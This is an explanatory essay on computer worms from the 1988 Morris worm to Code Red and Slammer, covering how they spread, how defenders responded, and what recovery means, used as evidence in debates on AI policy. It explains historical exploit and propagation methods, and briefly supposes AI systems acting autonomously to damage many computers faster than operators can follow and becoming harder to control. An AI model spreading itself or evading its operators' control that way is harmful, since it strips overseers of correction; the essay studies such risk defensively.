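# Computer worms from 1988 to 2026 as evidence on recovering from fast automated harm

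## Worms, recovery and the comparison with AI

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, traced the name in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) to John Brunner's 1975 science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which programs called tapeworms live inside computers and spread between them. Researchers at Xerox built real worms a few years after the novel to do useful work across many machines, although some got out of control during tests. Spafford was writing about a worm that broke into thousands of machines in November 1988 and disrupted the internet for days. Many more have followed. Worms are probably the best-documented case of a harm that spreads by itself, faster than people can respond, so they now turn up in arguments about artificial intelligence.

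### How a worm works

A worm finds a target, exploits a flaw in it, copies itself over, and runs any other code its author included.

The crudest way for a worm to find targets is to scan, trying network addresses in order or at random to see which machines answer. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) described faster ways, some of which nobody had yet seen in use. A worm's author can compile a list of likely victims before releasing it. The worm can also query a server that keeps a directory of other servers, as some online games do, or read the addresses stored on the machine it has just infected. Scanning produces traffic quite unlike ordinary use, so a device on the network can detect it and slow it down. But a worm that contacts only the machines its host already communicates with may look normal from any single point on the network.

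The next step is the exploit, code that uses a software flaw to gain control of a machine. The flaw is often a buffer overflow. The program under attack sets aside a fixed space for incoming data but never checks the data's length, so an overlong message spills into neighbouring memory. A carefully built message can use this to make the machine run the attacker's instructions. Weaver and colleagues put overflows and related attacks at roughly half of the major security flaws of the preceding twenty years. The 1988 worm also got into machines without using faulty code, by guessing passwords.

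A worm can copy itself to a new machine after breaking in or as part of the break-in. Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003, ran its exploit first, and the victim then connected back to the infecting machine to download the rest. Slammer, from the same year, fitted into a single packet, so the packet that broke in also delivered the whole worm. If every victim downloads the worm from one site, defenders can halt further distribution by taking that site down, but they can't do this when each infected machine passes on its own copy. Each new copy searches for more victims, so early growth is roughly exponential, and it is faster when there are more vulnerable machines.

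A worm's payload is what it does to a machine apart from spreading. In 2003 it was by far most common for worms to have no payload, or one that did not work. Weaver and colleagues' explanation was that a worm can still spread if its payload has a bug, but usually not if its spreading code does. A textbook chapter published by Pearson likewise treats the payload as optional, and the parts that locate targets and carry the infection as essential. A worm without a payload can still do harm. The 1988 worm wrote nothing to disk except its own copies, but it infected the same machines repeatedly, and they filled up with running processes until some failed completely.

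Other payloads open a back door that anyone can use, turn the machine into a relay for junk mail, flood a chosen website with traffic or collect private data. Ransomware and wipers matter most for recovery. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment for the key, while a wiper destroys data with no way to get it back. Malware that scrambles files without keeping a usable key is therefore a wiper, even if it displays a ransom demand.

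Weaver and colleagues noted that some viruses and email worms already carried data erasers on a time delay, and that a fast worm could start erasing data at once or encrypt it for extortion. They also treated the payload as independent of how a worm spreads and starts running, so the same spreading code can carry an eraser or no payload at all. The usual figures for an outbreak, its speed and reach, therefore give little idea of how much people will have to repair.

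A patch is a software update that removes a flaw. It protects machines that the worm has not yet reached. On an infected machine, it blocks reinfection through the same flaw but does not by itself remove the worm or restore deleted files. Weaver and colleagues observed that many available patches are not installed, partly through neglect and partly because institutions have to test an update before trusting their systems to it, and many save up several to test together. The scanning worms that they knew of had either attacked very small populations of machines or used flaws that were already public and largely patched.

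### Where a worm ends and a virus begins

Spafford defines a virus as code that adds itself to another program and cannot run until somebody runs that program. A worm runs by itself, but a virus has to wait for someone to open the infected file, which slows it down.

Specialists have never quite agreed on what separates a worm from a virus. *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a textbook chapter published by InformIT, classes worms as a kind of virus and acknowledges that even members of CARO, an organisation of antivirus researchers, disagree on the definition. The difficulty is usually with email worms. The ILOVEYOU program of 2000 was self-contained, as a worm should be, but it ran only when a recipient opened the attachment. Weaver and colleagues still called it a worm and based their distinction on activation, meaning whatever sets the code running on a new machine. Activation is slowest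 when the worm has to trick a person into running it, somewhat faster when it depends on a routine act such as logging in, and faster again when it uses a scheduled process such as an automatic updater. The fastest worms attack a service that is always running and need no human action.

"Without a person's help" clearly covers the last of these and excludes the trick attachment. The cases between are a matter of judgement, and the label matters little. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advised organisations not to spend much time sorting incidents into worms, viruses and other categories. Most malware by then combined several methods, and largely the same procedures worked for all of it. But how much human help a program needs still greatly affects how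 long defenders have to respond.

### Four meanings of "recovered"

When a firm says it has recovered from an attack, it may mean that its machines work again, its services are running, its data has been restored or, less often, that someone has compensated people and firms for their losses. Any of these can happen without the others.

Machines are the simplest. A technician removes the malware or reinstalls the system from scratch, and the computer starts and runs its programs.

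Services are the work the machines did, such as delivering email, taking bookings or admitting patients. Defenders often interrupt services themselves by disconnecting networks or shutting down whatever program the worm uses to get in. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore name two main parts of recovery, restoring the functions and data of infected machines and removing the temporary containment measures. Removing the measures can be the harder decision. Souppaya and Scarfone advise keeping them in place until so few infected or vulnerable machines remain that a new incident would matter little, and they leave the final decision to management, which has to weigh the harm of staying offline. Containment can also hinder recovery. In 1988 some sites disconnected from the internet to quarantine themselves, and Spafford reported that this hampered the spread of instructions for stopping the worm.

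Whether data can be recovered depends on what the worm's payload did and on the backups. Reinstalling the software on a wiped computer makes it work again but does not bring back the data. The owner can restore the data if a recent copy exists somewhere the worm could not reach. Otherwise, people have to reconstruct it from paper and memory or go without it. When a worm steals a file, the owner may still have it, but a backup cannot make it secret again.

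The fourth meaning concerns people who may never have touched an infected machine, such as a supplier who went unpaid or a patient whose operation the hospital put off. An insurer or a court may compensate some of them, but money cannot remedy some injuries. The official definitions do not cover these losses. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) adopts a US government definition of recovery as the full and timely restoration of impaired "capabilities or services". That is a reasonable target for the people who run the systems, but an organisation can meet it while its customers are still out of pocket.

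Bartock and colleagues also point out that recovery is usually a matter of degree, with different systems at different stages on any given day.

An invented case shows how one of the first three meanings of recovery can be met without the others. A worm carrying a wiper gets into a chain of opticians on a Monday night and erases all forty of its computers. On Tuesday the staff see customers using paper forms, so a reduced service is running while no machine works. By Thursday a technician has reinstalled every computer and can truthfully report that all forty are working. Online booking stays down for another week because the company that hosts it has blocked the chain's connection until it is sure the worm has gone. The eye-test records are restored from a backup three weeks old, so the results from those three weeks are permanently lost.

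### Why worms come into arguments about AI

A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to judge how a new case is likely to go, as motor insurers do with records of earlier accidents. There is no equally convenient record for AI systems that might act on their own and damage many computers faster than their operators could follow. Worms are an obvious candidate because they act without moment-to-moment instructions and work at machine speed, and investigators have taken many of them apart and published what they found. People disagree about how far the comparison holds for software that can change its plans.

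The comparison also bears on whether AI policy should favour resilience or nonproliferation, two strategies that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage it does; their examples include early warning systems, requirements to report adverse events, and help for defenders in adopting AI. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences to build or distribute models, or a ban on releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for nonproliferation, modelled on the treaty that keeps fissile material from terrorists. It proposes keeping AI chips in legitimate hands, guarding research and weights against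 theft, and building safeguards into models. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to centre on resilience and reject nonproliferation, which they think nobody could enforce for long and which would leave society relying on a few suppliers. They concede that some measures they recommend, including open release of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed.

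The 2025 essay cites the Windows worms of the 2000s as the classic example of what goes wrong when everybody depends on the same software. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan use worms as a precedent for resilience. They write that worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that society responded without restricting access to computers or the internet. It paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. They acknowledge that the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a brief period, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

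This history seems broadly right, but every item on the list makes the next worm less likely to get in, and none restores a machine, a service or a file after a worm has got in. The case for resilience also depends on recovery, since the same essay describes resilience as a capacity to respond to harm and recover from it. A good record on prevention can coexist with a poor record on repair, so judging recovery requires examining each outbreak separately.

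Citing worms as evidence about AI is also in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI risk has "no useful reference class", which they use to argue against putting probabilities on catastrophe. The two are consistent if the history of worms is used only to show which defences worked against one kind of fast automated harm, and what they failed to save. It cannot supply the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster. Even the lessons about defence apply to AI only as far as its harms resemble those of worms, so the doubt about reference classes is weaker here but remains.

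This modest use of the record requires establishing what limited each outbreak, what came back (in which of the four senses, and after how long), and what did not come back. A worm may stop because defenders patched and filtered, because it ran out of vulnerable machines, or because it reached a limit in its own code, and only the first is evidence that the defence worked. What did not come back is likely to be the hardest to establish, because firms have more reason to announce that their systems are running again than to publish a list of what they lost.

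## The Morris worm of 1988

The internet of 1988 joined about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, government laboratories and companies that did research. Each site looked after its own security, and nobody managed the network as a whole. On the evening of Wednesday 2 November, a program began copying itself from one computer to the next. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford later called it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The worm is named after Robert T. Morris, a Cornell University graduate student whom a federal jury convicted in 1990 of releasing it.

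Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis belonged to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that analyzed the worm's code that week. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that mail logs at Cornell show somebody testing one of the worm's methods from 19 October. The logs then show a launch, or a last test, just before 5:02 pm on 2 November, and a second machine infected two minutes later. Other investigators thought the outbreak began on a machine at MIT, which the worm's author had reached by remote login from Cornell.

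### Routes of entry

The worm had two parts. It first sent a 99-line bootstrap program as source code, which the target machine compiled. The bootstrap then connected back to the infecting machine and fetched two compiled versions of the main program. One ran on the Sun 3, a workstation, and the other on the VAX, a larger computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Both needed a version of the Unix operating system based on the one from the University of California, Berkeley. If neither version would start, the worm deleted its files and exited.

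To send the bootstrap, the worm first needed some way of giving commands to the other machine. It had four.

The first method used sendmail, the program that handled mail on most Berkeley-type systems. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a tester address a message to a set of commands instead of a person. The worm switched this option on over the network and sent its bootstrap in a message addressed to commands. According to Spafford, many vendors and administrators had left the option available because sendmail was so hard to configure. The method tended to fail at busy sites that stored incoming mail and processed it every 30 to 90 minutes, because the infecting copy waited only two minutes for the bootstrap to connect.

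The worm also attacked finger, a service that told people who was using a machine. It sent 536 bytes to a program that had set aside space for 512. This buffer overflow worked only on the VAX, and on a Sun the same message crashed the finger program. Spafford asked three Purdue graduate students to write a version of the attack for the Sun 3, and they took less than three hours.

The worm could guess passwords easily because Unix kept them encrypted in a file that any user could read. It encrypted its guesses and looked for matches. It tried the account name, that name doubled or reversed, the user's own names, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's online dictionary. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records that some sites reported more than half of their passwords broken this way. People often used the same password everywhere, so a correct guess could also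 open their accounts on other machines.

The fourth method used "trusted hosts", computers that users and administrators had listed as ones from which a person could log in without a password. Trust between two machines was often mutual, so the worm read these lists and tried to log in to the computers on them. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, investigated the outbreak. Its report, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), notes that trusted hosts let the worm spread quickly through a local network once it had entered one computer.

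Patches to sendmail and finger could not stop the worm from spreading through passwords and trusted hosts, because those routes depended on how people ran their systems. The types of machine the worm could run on limited its spread more firmly. Ohio State University escaped completely because all its known computers were of other types, an early example of how a mixture of platforms can protect a network. This limit partly reflected the author's choices. Spafford pointed out that the worm could have spread much further if it had also carried versions for other kinds of machine on the network. The bootstrap could transfer 20 files but the worm used only three, so some people speculated that the author had planned a more extensive version for later.

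### How copies piled up

The worm contained a check meant to stop copies from accumulating. Each new copy tried to contact any other copy on the same machine. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which of them would quit. But one copy in seven, chosen at random, never took part in the check. Spafford called these copies "immortal" and guessed that the worm's author wanted to defeat administrators who might run a fake worm to make real ones quit.

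Spafford records that a machine in the physics department of the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attacks through finger between midnight and 7:30 on Thursday morning, or about 30 an hour. Some of these may have failed, but suppose they all succeeded, at a steady rate, and that the check worked perfectly for every copy that used it. Of *n* copies that arrived, about *n*/7 would be immortal. The other 6*n*/7 would eliminate each other until one remained, leaving about *n*/7 + 1 permanent copies on the machine.

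| Time | Arrivals | Permanent copies if all use the check | Permanent copies if one in seven skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 hours | 90 | 1 | 14 |
| 7.5 hours | 225 | 1 | 33 |

The check removes most arriving copies, but under the one-in-seven rule the number running still rises for as long as the attacks continue. The table leaves out copies that had lost the exchange but not yet quit. A losing copy kept running until it had tried the obvious passwords and some of its word list against every account. If that took half an hour, about 13 more copies would be running at any moment. On an overloaded machine it would take longer, and more of these copies would build up.

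Some machines failed much faster than this. The load average is roughly the number of processes waiting for a turn on the processor. On a gateway machine, it was normally below 10 at night. The worm infected a gateway at the University of Utah at 11:49 pm, and the load average reached 100 within the next hour. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load average of 68. Each infection also ran the compiler, and the copies slept much of the time, so the load average doesn't give the number of worms. Even so, five permanent copies after an hour would hardly explain the load at Utah.

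Either the attacks there came much faster than at Chicago, or the check was failing in other ways. Eichin and Rochlis found several ways it could fail. If several copies reached an uninfected machine within a few seconds of each other, none found an existing copy to contact, so all tried to become the one that listened for newcomers. One succeeded, and the rest gave up and became immune to later checks. On a slow machine the exchange of numbers could time out, with the same result. Overload therefore produced more surviving copies, which made the overload worse. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause. Judging by the arithmetic, that rule could disable a machine overnight, but where the collapse took an hour, the timing faults seem at least as important.

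### Was the worm self-limiting?

Multiple copies of the worm could overload a machine, but for a while they also helped the worm spread. Each copy shuffled its list of targets differently, so several copies on one machine tended to attack different victims. Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine might spread the worm in proportion to the number of copies on it. A crashed machine could not infect others, but its neighbours could infect it again after it restarted. At Purdue, the worm was still getting back into machines on Thursday afternoon, more than 20 hours after its release.

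Overload made the worm obvious. It reached a gateway at Berkeley at 10:04 pm on Wednesday, and two of the staff found it shortly afterwards after noticing an unusual load. Eichin and Rochlis considered the flaws in the check critical to the worm's eventual failure because they led people to notice it and fight back. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks while it altered files.

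The overload therefore limited the worm mainly by alerting people, who still had to stop it, but it also made their work harder. When Spafford encountered the infection at Purdue at 7:30 on Thursday morning, his machines were too busy for him to read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

### The response, hour by hour

By 11:40 pm on Wednesday, less than seven hours after the release, researchers at Berkeley knew that the worm was using sendmail and remote logins. At about 2:30 am, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center posted the first public warning to a mailing list for network specialists.

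An hour later, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, sent an anonymous message to the same list with three steps for stopping the worm. One was a repair to finger, which none of the defenders is known to have suspected by then. The message was almost useless, because the machines that should have passed it on were overloaded or switched off. It reached MIT two days late, at 5:59 on Saturday morning, according to the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce.

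Just before 6 am on Thursday, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a patch for sendmail and suggested that administrators rename the compiler or the linker, the program that combines compiled code. Renaming was the more valuable advice because the worm had to build itself on each victim, so it could not infect a machine where it could not find these tools, whichever way it had got in. Defenders had an effective remedy about 13 hours after the launch.

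Getting the remedy to people took much longer. Spafford read Bostic's message at 8:18 am and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. His own message did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 pm. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the attack on finger by about 8 am, but the colleagues he emailed his explanation to did not read it for more than 12 hours.

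Some sites therefore installed the sendmail patch and thought they were safe. At 2:50 pm, Purdue staff found the worm back on patched machines, and Spafford warned that the patch was not enough by itself. According to Spafford, people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known this for over 12 hours without publicising it. Groups at Purdue and MIT worked out the finger attack again that evening. A mail fault kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the university, and MIT at first passed its findings to Berkeley only by telephone. Bostic sent out new patches for both programs at 7:19 pm, but the files were corrupted on the way, and many sites did not receive usable copies until Friday.

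At about 9 pm, Purdue confirmed a much simpler defence. The worm always built its main program in a file called "sh" in a particular temporary directory, so it could not create the file if an administrator had already made a directory called "sh" there. Administrators could do this with one command, without knowing how sendmail or finger worked.

By Friday evening, about two days after the release, most sites had removed the worm. Its code contained no instruction to stop, and it was still reinfecting machines when defenders closed the routes it used to spread. People therefore seem to have stopped it. Nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable, so the outbreak does not show whether defenders could have stopped the worm before it reached most of them.

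### The cost of disconnecting

Many sites responded by disconnecting from networks or shutting down machines. The MIT Media Lab shut down its mail and its link to the campus network late on Wednesday night, reconnected within a few hours, and disconnected again from Thursday morning until Friday afternoon. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines at one of its centres, and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the main research network at 11:30 am on Thursday and reopened them almost a day later.

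Eichin and Rochlis considered full isolation inconvenient but effective at keeping the worm out, and they called turning off only the mail a serious mistake. Turning off the mail did little to stop the worm, which could still use finger and stolen passwords, and it prevented instructions from arriving. It also harmed sites that had not disconnected, since many received their mail through other sites. At one major relay, the shutdown delayed some critical messages by up to 20 hours.

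A site that disconnected from the network protected its own machines at once, but it could no longer receive fixes or help other sites by passing fixes on and reporting what it had seen. Berkeley and MIT stayed connected throughout, and Eichin and Rochlis say this allowed the two groups to work together. GAO reports that many sites disconnected most of their computers but kept one or two running to study the worm and communicate with others.

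Even people who received a fix could not always tell whether to trust it. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site and could not tell which of several conflicting instructions were reliable. Eichin and Rochlis asked how anyone could know, late at night, that a patch bearing Bostic's name came from him and did not open a new security hole.

### What came back

Infected machines were fairly easy to clean. The worm deleted its files from disk once it was running, so an administrator could remove it by ending its processes. Keeping it out was harder, and staff at MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to clear their workstations while the machines kept infecting each other. Cleaning one computer achieved little until its neighbours were clean too or someone had blocked the routes the worm used to get in.

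Services took longer to restore than machines. Spafford found that some sites had still not reconnected to the internet more than three weeks after the outbreak, though their machines may well have been working for most of that time.

There was little data to recover, because the worm had no destructive payload. GAO reports that it did not destroy or alter files, intercept private mail or reveal passwords. The response is therefore no evidence of how well these institutions could have restored lost work. At first, nobody could be sure that the worm had done no damage, and people feared hidden harm while they looked for a cure. On Thursday, staff at one MIT laboratory reloaded part of a machine's disk from tape so that they could start from software they trusted. They also checked file by file that the worm had changed nothing on another machine. Most of the reassurance came from reading the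 worm's code, which two groups had finished decompiling by Friday morning. Spafford cautioned that his conclusion held only if there had been a single version of the worm. He thought a second version highly unlikely, but nobody had organised a comparison of copies from different sites.

People lost working time and computer time. A researcher at Harvard put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated $100,000, mostly in staff time. Together, these losses exceed the bottom of the range, so if the estimates are roughly right, the total must have been well above $100,000. The upper limit is harder to check because few sites estimated their losses.

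### The figure of 6,000 machines

Most accounts say the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The number goes back to a television interview at MIT on the Thursday evening. Two MIT officials told the crew that the internet had 60,000 host computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied that percentage to all 60,000. Some explained the calculation, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked alongside the officials, say the 10 per cent was "a pure guess".

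Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other places, because the share of vulnerable machines varied widely. It was zero at Ohio State and at least a third among the machines that SRI shut down. The Harvard researcher who estimated the cost also questioned users over the internet, and he thought 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines was more accurate. This estimate is also questionable, because according to a Stanford report quoted by Eichin and Rochlis, the worm reached "most" of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. Taken literally, that would mean more than 1,250 infections at one university.

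GAO found no official count of infected machines, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. The number was probably in the thousands, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure or a reliable estimate of what share of vulnerable machines escaped infection.

### The founding of CERT

On 8 November, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a meeting in Baltimore to review the outbreak. More than 75 researchers and administrators attended, but no software vendors did. The response to the worm had depended on people who happened to know each other. Spafford had started a mailing list that eventually had more than 300 recipients, and others had telephoned friends. Many administrators outside these circles learned of the worm from newspapers or television. Users who found it often did not know whom to tell. The meeting's report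 called for a central place to receive reports and send out solutions.

DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that had built the internet's first network, responded before the end of the year by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. Universities and vendors had always dealt with break-ins on their own systems, but nobody had done so for the internet as a whole. CERT gave every site one place to call at any hour and put people in touch with experts who might solve their problem. It also issued warnings and fixes under a name that administrators could learn to trust. CERT kept working between emergencies, whereas the volunteers of November had returned to their ordinary jobs.

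GAO welcomed the new response centres but did not think they were sufficient. It wanted a group drawn from the federal agencies that funded the network to set security policy for all of it. A coordinator could announce a fix, but a vendor still had to write it and each site had to install it. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and finger. One large vendor said that a single repair required about 12 patches for different machines and versions of Unix, and that it had to check each patch for new flaws. In November and December, intruders broke into several more internet sites through known flaws. In one case the vendor had not supplied a fix, and in another the site had the fix but had not installed it.

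## Code Red and Slammer, 2001 to 2003

Administrators could have patched their machines before Code Red began exploiting a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, on 12 July 2001. The security firm eEye published details of the flaw, a buffer overflow, on 18 June, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. According to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* (2002), two eEye researchers worked through the night to analyze the worm and named it partly after the soft drink that kept them awake.

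Each infected machine sent the exploit to addresses chosen by a random-number generator. In this version, every copy started the generator from the same fixed values, so all the copies worked through the same lists of addresses. A new copy mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried, so the worm spread slowly.

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version with a random starting value began to spread. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and at its peak it infected over 2,000 a minute. Moore and his co-authors counted the machines mainly with a network telescope, a block of unused addresses whose incoming traffic reveals worms scanning at random. Their telescope covered one in every 256 internet addresses.

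The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had set each copy to spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month and then flood the White House website with traffic. Some owners had patched, restarted or disconnected their machines during the day, but most infected machines stopped spreading the worm only in the last hour before midnight. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, concluded that the worm had by then found most of the machines it was going to find, because the number of copies had levelled off a few hours earlier. Moore and colleagues also saw growth slowing, though they thought the worm would have infected more machines if it had continued. Defenders therefore did little to end the outbreak of 19 July, which ended because the worm was running out of machines to infect and then reached a date set in its code.

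The attack on the White House website was easy to disable because the worm targeted a fixed IP address and first checked that a server there was answering. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, warned against expecting the next worm to have these weaknesses. Code Red could easily have corrupted data or reformatted disks, and they thought luck more than diligence was keeping the internet stable.

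### How fast a scanning worm grows

Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that *N* of these addresses belong to machines that a worm can infect. A probe sent to a random address then has a chance of *N*/2³² of reaching one of them. If an infected machine sends *s* probes a second, the number of vulnerable machines it reaches each second is, on average,

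*K* = *sN* / 2³²

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) gives this formula in slightly different notation. Staniford and his co-authors had estimated *K* directly by fitting a curve to Code Red's traffic.

At the start of an outbreak, almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so each infected machine produces *K* new infections a second. The newly infected machines spread the worm at the same rate, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially. It multiplies by *e* to the power *Kt* in *t* seconds and doubles every (ln 2)/*K* seconds, or about 0.693/*K*.

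Later on, the worm wastes more of its probes on machines it already has. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Only a fraction 1 − *a* of the vulnerable machines it reaches are new, so the share grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *K a* (1 − *a*)

The solution is *a* = *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is *e* to the power *K*(*t* − *T*), and *T* is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. This is the logistic curve, which epidemiologists use for diseases that spread through a population of fixed size. It looks exponential at first, is steepest at the halfway point, and then flattens as the remaining vulnerable machines become hard to find.

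The model assumes that every infected machine probes at the same constant rate and that nobody patches, disconnects or uses a firewall, but it still fitted Code Red reasonably well. Staniford and colleagues found that *K* was about 1.8 an hour, so early in the outbreak each infected server found about 1.8 others every hour. Moore's group put *K* at 1.6. The two published estimates of the probe rate are 6 and 11 a second per machine. With *N* at 359,000, the formula gives a *K* of 1.8 for the lower rate and 3.3 for the higher. An error of a factor of two would not be surprising in a model this simple.

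The formula also shows that a worm's author can make up for a small *N* with a large *s*. A worm with a tenth as many potential victims spreads just as fast if it probes ten times as often.

### The return of Code Red

Code Red remained active after 19 July on infected machines whose clocks had the wrong date. On 1 August, the date check in its code allowed it to spread everywhere again. A contributor to *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, had warned that patching was slow and that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected within hours. By midnight on 1 August, Moore's group had seen the worm at about 275,000 addresses.

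This time *K* was only about 0.7. Since the worm had not changed, Staniford and his co-authors inferred that *N* had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of its July value, and that owners had therefore fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. A direct survey found less patching. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 machines at random from those infected on 19 July and checked whether they still had the flaw. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day up to the end of July, and it stood at 32 per cent when the worm returned. Patching therefore seems to explain only part of the slower growth. Some internet providers had also blocked the worm's traffic, which lowers *K* without fixing the vulnerable machines.

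The share of patched machines doubled to 64 per cent after the worm started spreading again. It took sixteen days for most of the affected machines to be fixed, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. On 14 August about 60 per cent of the affected machines in the United States had the patch, against 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China. Many owners may not have known that the warnings applied to them. The number of active infections rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home, whereas a company's public web server normally runs overnight. Moore's group suspected that many of these machines were office computers running web server software without their users' knowledge.

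Code Red was easy to remove because it existed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart erased it. But restarting left the machine vulnerable. With 359,000 machines each sending 6 to 11 probes a second, a given address would have received a probe every 18 to 33 minutes on average. The worm reinfected many machines while their owners were installing the patch, and it also got into the Microsoft site that distributed updates.

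On 4 August somebody released Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw. It survived a restart and installed a back door that gave outsiders complete control of the machine. Applying the patch did not close the back door. Nimda, a worm that appeared on 18 September, spread in at least five ways, including through these back doors, so it could infect machines that had not been fully cleaned after Code Red II.

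The firm Computer Economics estimated that recovering from Code Red and its successors cost more than $2.6 billion, or about $7,000 for each machine infected on 19 July. That seems high, since a restart and a free patch would have fixed most of those machines, but the total also includes Code Red II. A count of infected addresses can include the same machine many times, because internet providers often give a computer a new address when it reconnects. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore's group saw infections at two million addresses, but never more than 143,000 in the same ten minutes.

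### Slammer's single packet

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and MSDE, a smaller version that other software could include. A researcher had found the flaw, another buffer overflow, the previous July. Microsoft released a patch before anyone announced the flaw publicly, so administrators had about six months to install it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

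Code Red had to open a connection before it could send its exploit. It sent a connection request to a random address and waited for a reply. Most random addresses have no web server, so the attempt usually timed out. Running about a hundred attempts in parallel helped, but each one still spent most of its time waiting, so network delay, or latency, limited the worm's speed.

Slammer could exploit the flaw in SQL Server without opening a connection, because the program accepted messages over UDP, a simpler method in which the sender transmits a packet without waiting for a reply. The worm's code was only 376 bytes long, and with headers it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, about a tenth of the size of Code Red. An infected machine ran a short loop that picked a random address, sent the packet and picked another. Only the capacity of its internet link, and to some extent the machine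 itself, limited its speed. A link carrying 100 million bits a second has room for about 30,000 of these packets a second. The highest rate researchers saw from one machine was 26,000 packets a second, and the average per machine early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

The formula gives a similar figure. If the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, as Moore and his co-authors report, *K* was 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 a second. With *N* at 75,000, each machine must have sent about 4,700 probes a second.

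| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Size | about 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes with headers |
| Probes a second from each machine | 6 to 11 | about 4,000 at first |
| Published estimate of *K* | 1.6 an hour | 7 a minute |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time worked out as ln 2/*K* | 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |

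The last two rows disagree because both published doubling times match 1/*K*, the time in which an outbreak grows by a factor of *e*, rather than ln 2/*K*. If the estimates of *K* are right, the number of infected machines doubled about every 6 seconds for Slammer and every 26 minutes for Code Red. Slammer's *K* of 7 a minute would require 6,700 probes a second from each of 75,000 machines, or about 125,000 vulnerable machines at the observed 4,000 probes a second. The larger population is possible, since the count of 75,000 is a minimum. The uncertainty does not affect the comparison between the worms, because the same factor applies to both. Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red, through a population that was probably much smaller.

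### Why the last infections took longer

Even with the slower doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the model overestimates how fast Slammer spread. Sixteen doublings from one machine take 136 seconds and produce 65,536 infections. The full logistic curve, which allows for probes wasted on infected machines, reaches 90 per cent of the vulnerable population after about two and three-quarter minutes.

The real outbreak followed the curve for roughly the first 40 seconds, until the links began to fill up. Vern Paxson (2004), in *looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*, a message to network operators, explained that a single infected machine could often use all the capacity of its site's internet link. A second infected machine behind a full link added nothing to the worm's total output, because the two had to share the link's capacity. The model's assumption that each new infection adds another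 *s* probes a second therefore no longer held.

After about three minutes, Slammer's output levelled off at a little over 55 million probes a second across the whole internet. By then the average infected machine was sending only about 700 probes a second, and some networks had failed under the load. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million.

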